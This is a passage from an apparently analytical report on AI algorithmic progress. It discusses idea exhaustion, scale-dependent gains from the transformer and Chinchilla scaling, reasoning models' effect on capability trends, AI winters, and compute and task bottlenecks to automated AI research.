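Suppose that h is 0.4, p is 0.1 and q is 1. One unit of spending picks 25% of the apples if it goes to AI and about 10% if it goes to people. Ten units pick 40% with AI and 63% with people. AI picks more in total until spending on each reaches about five units. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on AI and everything after that on people. At the switch, a third of the apples have been picked, which would have taken 4.1 units with people alone. From then on, people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit of spending as they would have without AI.

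In this model, a new generation of AI causes a one-off jump in progress, and then the old pace returns until a better system can find harder ideas. Most other models of AI research predict a lasting speed-up, because they treat AI as making researchers more productive or adding more of them. They also use a single number, such as A, to represent all technical knowledge. Cunningham and Shetty track the remaining easy and hard ideas separately, so the value of an AI system depends on who has already searched for them. For example, running the same system twice on the same code yields much less than twice the gain of running it once.

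The competition data fit this pattern. Contestants credited AI systems with help on four recent records, and the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow code with faster library functions, and the other combined two operations on the chip. By contrast, the 21% cut came from Muon, a new method that people devised for updating a model during training. Developers have since used it to train several large models. All this evidence dates from early 2026 or before, so it is better evidence that AI systems' reach is limited than of where the limit is now.

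Even if the model is right, overall progress may look smooth, because companies release new systems often, people's discoveries create new easy improvements for AI to find, and AI helps people with their work. The basic model leaves out all three, along with the limited supply of computing for experiments. In a version where AI finds the improvements that make the next AI more capable, progress can continue without people, but only if enough of those improvements are just beyond the current AI's abilities.

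### Does a breakthrough narrow the search?

Adding researchers adds fewer independent chances at a large discovery if they all work on the same approach. Lu, Bao and colleagues argue that this has happened in AI in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026). They think breakthroughs combine ideas that the current approach has not yet absorbed, so a field that converges on one successful approach may use up the variety of ideas needed to develop the next one.

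Researchers analysed 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. For each year, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across them. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced, and had reached 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period, and 54% of the 918,862 recorded moves by authors between AI, systems and theory ended in AI.

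Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas emerged and died out, treating each noun as an idea. They counted a noun as established in a given year if it appeared in at least ten papers that year and the next, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new nouns rose after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and again after the Transformer, and fell back each time. In each period, the number of active nouns followed an S-shaped curve, then dropped below the curve's ceiling. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The same method showed a similar cycle in structural biology after two breakthroughs in determining protein shapes.

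The finding that attention has narrowed is the strongest, since it holds whether the count uses five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper. The claim that ideas are running out is much weaker. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that researchers can describe a new method in old words, and that a fashionable word need not stand for a discovery. The Transformer also arrived while computing power, investment and commercial demand were all growing, so its effect cannot be isolated from the data. Much industrial research is unpublished and therefore missing from the data.

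The most recent decline is especially uncertain. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion, and their definition of an established noun requires data from the following year. AI also kept gaining more new nouns and losing fewer old ones than the rest of computer science. The study does not measure capability or algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency continued to grow quickly after 2017 while attention was narrowing. Concentrating on one approach may have contributed to that growth, even if it leaves fewer people looking for the next approach.

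## Breakthroughs in AI that changed what computing power could buy

Some discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency once without changing the returns to further spending. Others, called scale-dependent improvements, have an advantage over older methods that grows with the amount of training compute, so each later increase in compute improves capability more than it would have with the old method. Such an improvement can look minor when researchers first test it on a small model, and turn out years later to account for most of a field's progress.

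### Deep networks on graphics processors

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the outputs match the examples. Most of this training is multiplication that can run in parallel, which suits graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two of these chips to train AlexNet for the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

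The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8% the year before, so AlexNet's gain equalled more than four years of progress at that pace, though a single year is weak evidence of a trend. Progress remained faster after this jump. The winners' error rates were 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, a fall of between a quarter and a half each year, compared with less than a tenth in the year before AlexNet.

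The main ideas were already in use in 1989, when researchers used a similar network to read handwritten digits. Andrej Karpathy later rebuilt that network at its original size with modern training techniques and cut its error rate by 60%, according to the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That is a modest return on three decades of better methods. Much larger networks needed far more compute and labelled images, and researchers had both by 2012.

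As methods improved, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Google also invested quickly, buying the AlexNet researchers' new company within six months of the contest and the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. But AlexNet can't be the only reason spending grew. By the estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute was already growing 4- to 5-fold a year from 2010, two years before the contest.

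### The transformer

Before 2017, the best language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each step has to wait for the one before, which wastes much of a graphics processor's capacity, and details from early in the text tend to fade from the summary. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in June 2017, compares each word directly with the others in the passage and can process all the words at once during training.

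The transformer's first results gave little sign of its later importance. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it beat the previous best system by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The larger benefit came when developers trained much bigger models. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes estimates of training compute: 1.9 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 (2019), 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023), an 11,000-fold rise in four years. Large investments began about two years after the transformer's discovery, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

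### Scaling laws and their correction

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that spending more on transformers had a predictable return. They found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, fell along a smooth curve as models, datasets and training compute grew. A developer could now train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which it had trained with about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2.

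Kaplan's team also gave a recipe for dividing the compute. A developer with ten times as much should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was wrong, and that the model and the data should each grow by about 3.2 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites later studies that traced the error to the small size of the original experiments, a failure to count some of the models' parameters, and a training setting that Kaplan's team had held constant. Hoffmann's team fitted this formula:

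loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and dataset. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, the limited size of the model added 0.05 to its loss and the limited data added 0.25. DeepMind then used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model's size now added 0.08 and the data 0.16, so the loss above 1.69 fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

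By the same formula, the new recipe could match Gopher with about a quarter of the compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of 2 to 4. The ECI results are consistent with this. Chinchilla scores 7 points higher than Gopher, which corresponds to about 2.9 times the effective compute at 6.5 points per natural-log unit, although both scores have wide error ranges.

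A developer can correct this mistake only once, but the benefit grows with scale, because the two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge in larger runs. For a developer who had followed the old recipe exactly, the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴. DeepMind had not followed it exactly with Gopher, since the recipe would have allotted the model only about 115 billion tokens. This may be why the gain in practice was smaller.

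### How much of the progress depends on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of language-model training rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In their main model, they assumed that better methods multiply efficiency by the same amount in small and large training runs. They also tried versions in which the benefit of scale could change, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. Because historical data could not show which assumption was right, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments.

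The researchers first replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older equivalent. The components included the rule that determines each unit's output, the method of keeping signals within a suitable range, the way the model tracks word order, and the procedure for updating the model during training. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and a few accounted for most of the savings.

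The savings also overlapped. If the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, had multiplied together, the modern transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at this small scale, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, brings the total to about 76, almost 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

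The next experiment compared designs across a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The researchers trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with four components changed back to older versions. For each design they fitted a curve:

loss − 1.9 = k × (training compute)^(−a)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text. The exponent a, which determines how much extra compute reduces the avoidable loss, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The refinements made to the transformer since 2017 therefore barely changed the exponent. Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable loss by 14% with an LSTM and by 19% with a modern transformer. Halving that loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a modern transformer.

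The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at the smallest scale measured and 29-fold at a larger one. Extending the curves gives 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites two fairly close estimates, 60-fold from Ho and colleagues and 20- to 50-fold at about 10¹⁹ operations from another study. At a threefold gain a year, a 60-fold improvement equals nearly four years of progress. But any single multiplier applies at only one scale, because the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

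Extending the curves again, to the 1.3 × 10²² operations typical of notable models in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes covered, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
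| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. But at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Developers with small budgets gained much less from the same published research.

The measured difference between the designs is reliable, but the 2023 figures are much less certain. The largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures assume that the curves hold over another 100,000-fold increase. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total would range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. LSTMs might also do better at large scale if they were tuned as much as transformers have been. In these tests, though, the two scale-dependent changes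 accounted for most of the gain.

The 88% share could be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs that found much larger gains than the twofold gain assumed here, and that those gains grow with compute. Reclassifying the twofold gain as scale-dependent, without changing its size, would raise the share to 97%.

The experiments did not test the effect of better training data, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The breakdown's total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data may explain part of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most progress. A newer model may be worse than an old one at predicting internet spam or badly formatted web pages and still be far more useful, so a test of loss on ordinary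 web text can miss the benefit of better data. Millidge also notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. That revenue shows that developers value data highly, but it doesn't measure how much of their models' improvement comes from data.

### When better methods have to wait for compute

The usual formula for effective compute, A × T, implies that better methods help immediately and by the same factor at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider this formula wrong for past AI progress, given the evidence from LSTMs and transformers. They propose an extreme alternative in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T like this:

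C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose a developer starts with A = 10 and T = 10. A discovery raises A to 1,000, and the developer then buys more compute in tenfold steps.

| Stage | A | T | C under A × T | C under min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| After the discovery | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| First tenfold rise in compute | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
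| Second tenfold rise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Third tenfold rise | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

In the alternative model, the benefit of a single discovery arrives in stages, as the developer buys compute. The discovery has no effect at first. Each of the next two tenfold rises in compute then multiplies capability by 100, rather than by 10, as it would without the discovery. By the third, compute has overtaken the methods, and capability again grows only tenfold.

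This can mislead anyone who estimates efficiency from past results. A researcher who assumes C = A × T would calculate A as C divided by T, which in the table gives 10 before and after the discovery, then 100, then 1,000. Efficiency seems to improve steadily for years, although nobody has discovered anything since the first step. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds a similar effect with real designs. Over a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

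If past progress worked this way, a halt in the growth of training compute would also slow the gains from better methods. Forethought estimated from an earlier version of the *On the Origin* figures that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose training runs grew at the historical pace, and about every 13 months for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the efficiency gains at that fixed size came from the transformer.

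Scale also affects which ideas researchers find. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson writes that his team at the University of Chicago concluded that the methods that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and check. Forethought adds that large budgets make such methods harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin at the scale of current training runs.

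Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed budget. They also had no way to test methods that needed far more compute than they had. With a fixed budget, they might develop better methods for small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Compute grew while methods improved, so the historical record does not show how fast methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

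### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. To train a reasoning model, a developer gives it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its working at length, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

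Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually clean comparison because they started from the same base model. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which had much more reinforcement learning, 25 days later. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 took only about 18% more training compute than V3. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit of effective compute, that increase would ordinarily add about 1 point, and a gain of 6.6 points would take about 2.8 times the effective compute.

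*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a higher estimate, in which the switch to reasoning models was worth ten times the pretraining compute. In either case, the gain requires the model to use more compute for every answer.

Spending on conventional models was buying less capability. GPT-4.5, a very large conventional model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, about 4 points below o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI reasoning model released a month earlier. Developers quickly moved compute into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. An xAI slide implied that the two stages used equal amounts of compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025, though Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit.

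This quick shift is also the main reason to expect a temporary benefit. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to its total compute. Going from 10% to 100% adds 82%, and another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. The essay *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a large share of compute. Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect, because if time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they end up about ten times as long as they would have been.

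The ECI showed no slowdown between December 2025 and June 2026, when the best score rose by 7.4 points, or about 15 points a year. But a commenter on the essay said that growth in the time horizon at 80% success seemed to return to its earlier pace after o3. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a lower level. If so, larger base models would make further reinforcement learning more productive, and its gains could last longer than its share of the budget suggests.

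### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has looked for a change in the ECI trend three times. Its first analysis, which used models released up to December 2025, fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set a new record. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the ratio of the two slopes was 1.3 to 3.1. A single line fitted worse, but Epoch AI did not test a curve that steepens gradually.

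Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight types of curve predicted later results from earlier ones. It used the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, the best predictions came from separate lines for conventional and reasoning models, with a jump between them and the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

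In an updated analysis using Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the trend line rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for conventional ones. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the conventional line at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

There is good evidence that reasoning caused the jump, since the two DeepSeek models share a base model and differ by a similar amount. The role of reasoning in the steeper slope is much less clear, partly because the first analysis's 90% range for the date of the change ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before the first reasoning models came out. Growth in time horizons sped up in October 2024, which fits the release of those models better.

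GPT-4 also strongly affects the earlier slope. It was far ahead of its rivals when it came out in March 2023, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no model since has led the ECI for even a third as long. It is the only record-setter on the conventional line from before 2024. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine record-setters, from February 2024 to February 2025, rises about 11 points a year instead of 6. The jump to reasoning models barely changes, but the later slope is then only about 1.3 times the earlier one. Either GPT-4 was a lucky outlier that makes 2023 look slow, or progress really stalled for a year and recovered before reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models don't explain most of the change in slope in either case.

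The cause of the steeper line is harder to isolate because Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The line therefore also includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025 and 2026, such as larger budgets. Epoch AI notes that developers increased reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer at about the same time. Some of this work may have improved conventional models before o1-preview came out.

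WeirdML is some evidence that the speed-up was narrow. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Reasoning models probably brought a one-off gain worth five to nine months of earlier progress, and some lasting acceleration in tasks with checkable answers.

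### AI winters

At times, returns have also been so disappointing that funders withdrew. People in the field call these periods AI winters, and the main ones began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

Much early AI worked by searching through possible sequences of steps, for example to prove a theorem or plan a robot's movements. If there are ten options at each step, looking one step further takes ten times as much compute. Programs that did well on toy problems therefore improved little on faster machines. The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a central criticism in a 1973 report for the British government, which then cut support for AI at most universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also reduced its funding for open-ended AI research.

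AI funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules based on interviews with specialists. Some saved companies a lot of money on narrow tasks. But each new subject needed its own rules, and large rule collections were expensive to maintain, so extra spending did not produce more general ability. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work.

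Yet some of the most valuable ideas about neural networks, including the digit-reading network in 1989 and the LSTM in 1997, came from years when funding was scarce. The computers of the time weren't powerful enough to show the full value of either, so a funder judging them by immediate results would have had little reason to pay for more.

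## Shortages that hold back spending on researchers or computing

A single company can also run short of computing power for a few years, because it can hire researchers within months but needs much longer to build a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, a planned cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. Until the chips arrive, spending on more researchers may achieve little, because they lack the computing power to test their ideas.

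### How easily one input replaces another

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it combines labour (L), which can come from people or AI systems, with experimental compute (E):

R = [w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labour. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is unrelated to the S-shaped curve in the ECI formula. At σ = 0, research effort depends only on whichever input is scarcer. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = L^w × E^(1−w). Doubling both inputs doubles R at any σ, so a bottleneck arises only when a developer can't increase both.

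Suppose the weights are equal and compute stays fixed while labour grows.

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.833 | 2.8-fold | 6.0-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | none |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 30-fold | none |

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to R = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E). With L = 10 and E = 1, R = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Adding labour shrinks only the 0.05 term, so R can never exceed 2 while E stays at 1. R has a similar ceiling for any σ below 1.

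A shortage also raises the value of the scarce input. At σ = 0.5, a developer that starts with L = 1 and E = 1 gains 33% from doubling its compute. If it first increases labour tenfold, it gains 83% from doubling compute but only 5% from doubling labour again. Spending can therefore seem to have little effect for a year or two, then produce rapid gains when the new chips arrive.

Equal weights probably overstate labour's contribution. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, with a central estimate of two-thirds. At σ = 1, each input's weight equals its share of spending, so ten times the labour would raise research effort only 2.2-fold. The returns to extra labour alone would then be a third of the full returns to research (r), which lowers Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models from 1.89 and 0.95 to about 0.6 and 0.3.

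### Evidence from four AI companies

Companies' choices offer some evidence about σ. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company that minimises its costs should respond by using more compute per researcher. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, such a company's compute per researcher rises by σ%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took pay from company accounts where they could and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites, and used the rental price of chips as the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute per employee had risen proportionally more than the price of compute had fallen relative to pay, as one would expect if the two inputs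 replace each other easily.

But researchers may need bigger experiments as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used to train a frontier model. Training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if labour were a poor substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

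| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. It therefore implies a ceiling, though a high one of roughly 300-fold with equal weights.

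Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer so much. The near-frontier version depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio changed. Staff numbers also include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues on a 2026 paper that calls the findings inconclusive.

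### Can better experiments replace more compute?

Other estimates of σ come from the wider economy, mostly from studies of labour and physical capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts their range at about 0.45 to 0.87. One study of American manufacturing found 0.7. If that value applied to AI research, the research could speed up to only about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers were added.

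Forethought argues that these figures overstate how much of a bottleneck compute is. The ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold in the underlying data, whereas automated research could raise it many thousandfold. The figures also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods σ tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because producers reorganise their work around whichever input has become plentiful. A washing-machine factory can't do much with a million extra engineers, but an AI company could use them to design more informative experiments, stop failing experiments early and test ideas on smaller models.

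When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The usual reply is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and the number of these a developer can run does not rise when the largest runs grow too. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good objection to a σ near zero but a weaker one to a moderate shortage, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Private companies' share of the chips was also rising, so leading laboratories may have lost fewer experiments than the world as a whole.

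The dispute therefore depends partly on whether small experiments predict what will work at scale. Evidence from the transformer suggests that they often don't, at least for the discoveries that matter most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with less compute try to out-think their richer rivals, and credits DeepSeek with two inventive methods, one for the transformer's attention mechanism and one for reinforcement learning. But checking that a method scales still takes a lot of compute, which gives richer companies an advantage.

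Researchers at AI companies disagree about how much it would help to run better experiments. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading companies were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each member of staff and that each copy thought 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress only 2 to 20 times faster. With equal weights, those answers correspond to a σ between 0.5 and 0.93.

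Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They expected the largest savings in small experiments, where writing the code often costs more than running it. Some work, such as finding better prompts or specialising an existing model, needs little compute at all. They disagreed about how much AI could improve the choice of experiments. One thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit any improvement, while another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might pick more of them. One also warned that training on human feedback might do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3, so a test on a small model could lead researchers to reject a good idea.

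The interviews date from March 2024 and the sample is tiny, but the interviewees had run such experiments. In a later note, Forethought judges any ceiling below tenfold implausible and settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1, which is towards the optimistic end of what the interviewees said. It also suggests that the choice of σ within this range makes little difference early on. But by the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labour already gives a 10-fold speed-up at 0.833 and a 32-fold one at 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposite extreme and treats experimental compute as the only research input, partly to keep its model simple.

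### The tasks that AI cannot do

Research labour also combines different kinds of work. An AI system may write code far faster than any person and still be unable to decide which research direction is worth a year's work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) divides research into many tasks and examines how much faster a fixed budget produces progress as AI improves. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that machines do, their productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks.

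Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ, so that θ = −1 is the same as σ = 0.5. His main example assumes this value, with machines doing half of all tasks and taking a third of the budget. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines become m times as productive, progress speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = [(2 − ρ) / (3√m) + 2ρ/3]^(−2)

The term 2ρ/3 represents the people who remain, and it doesn't shrink however large m becomes.

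| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are 100 times as productive | Limit if machines are infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 3.4-fold | 4-fold |
| 50% | 6.8-fold | 9-fold |
| 90% | 59-fold | 225-fold |
| 100% | 225-fold | none |

Almost all of the gain comes late. Automating the first quarter of human tasks raises the speed-up from 2.0 to 3.4, but automating the last tenth raises it from 59 to 225. A laboratory might automate most of its work over several years with modest results, then speed up sharply when AI masters the one skill that had been holding back the rest. That last advance could be small in itself but have a large effect, because it lets the laboratory use the productivity already gained in the other tasks.

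This release happens only if no other bottleneck lies behind the one that disappears. If experiments take two-thirds of an AI company's budget, then even AI that did all the other work infinitely well would make progress only 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

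The choice of θ matters a great deal. Jones's main evidence for setting θ to −1 is an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median estimate was about −1 and every field appeared to have bottlenecks. However, that study compared teams of people rather than people with machines. Jones also points to past cases in which one task became vastly easier. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has not by itself made drug design much faster. These cases are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but they can't be used to estimate θ precisely for AI research.

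Tadepalli assumes somewhat weaker bottlenecks. His σ of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, and his range runs from 0 to 0.83. If AI does a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing, research effort can reach at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what human researchers could do alone. For α = 90%, this limit is about 370 times at a σ of 0.61 and 100 times at 0.5.

The computing needed to run AI systems also limits research effort. In Tadepalli's model, research effort can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI. If a company has only enough chips to run AI systems that do as much work as its existing staff, automating more tasks can at most double its research effort, because the same chips have to cover more work.

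### Growth spurts

Bottlenecks can also lie in the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, whose efficiencies are A₁ and A₂. If the compute costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts start at 2, so A is 1, and AI can improve only the second part, making it four times as efficient every year. In the fourth year, AI becomes able to improve the first part at the same rate.

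| Year | A₁ | A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.60 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 1.88 | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | 128 | 1.97 | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 512 | 7.88 | 300% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the early burst a growth spurt. AI improves the second part at the same rate throughout, but by the third year that part accounts for under 2% of the cost, so further improvements to it hardly matter. Someone could therefore mistake the first year's progress for a permanent speed-up in research, or the third year's slowdown for a sign that AI research had run out of ideas. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, progress does slow because AI has used up the ideas it can find.

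A spurt can also end because a component reaches a natural limit. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency, whereas some other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which take many resources to test. They base this prediction on first principles and recommend that companies record which kinds of algorithm AI improves.

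### Data

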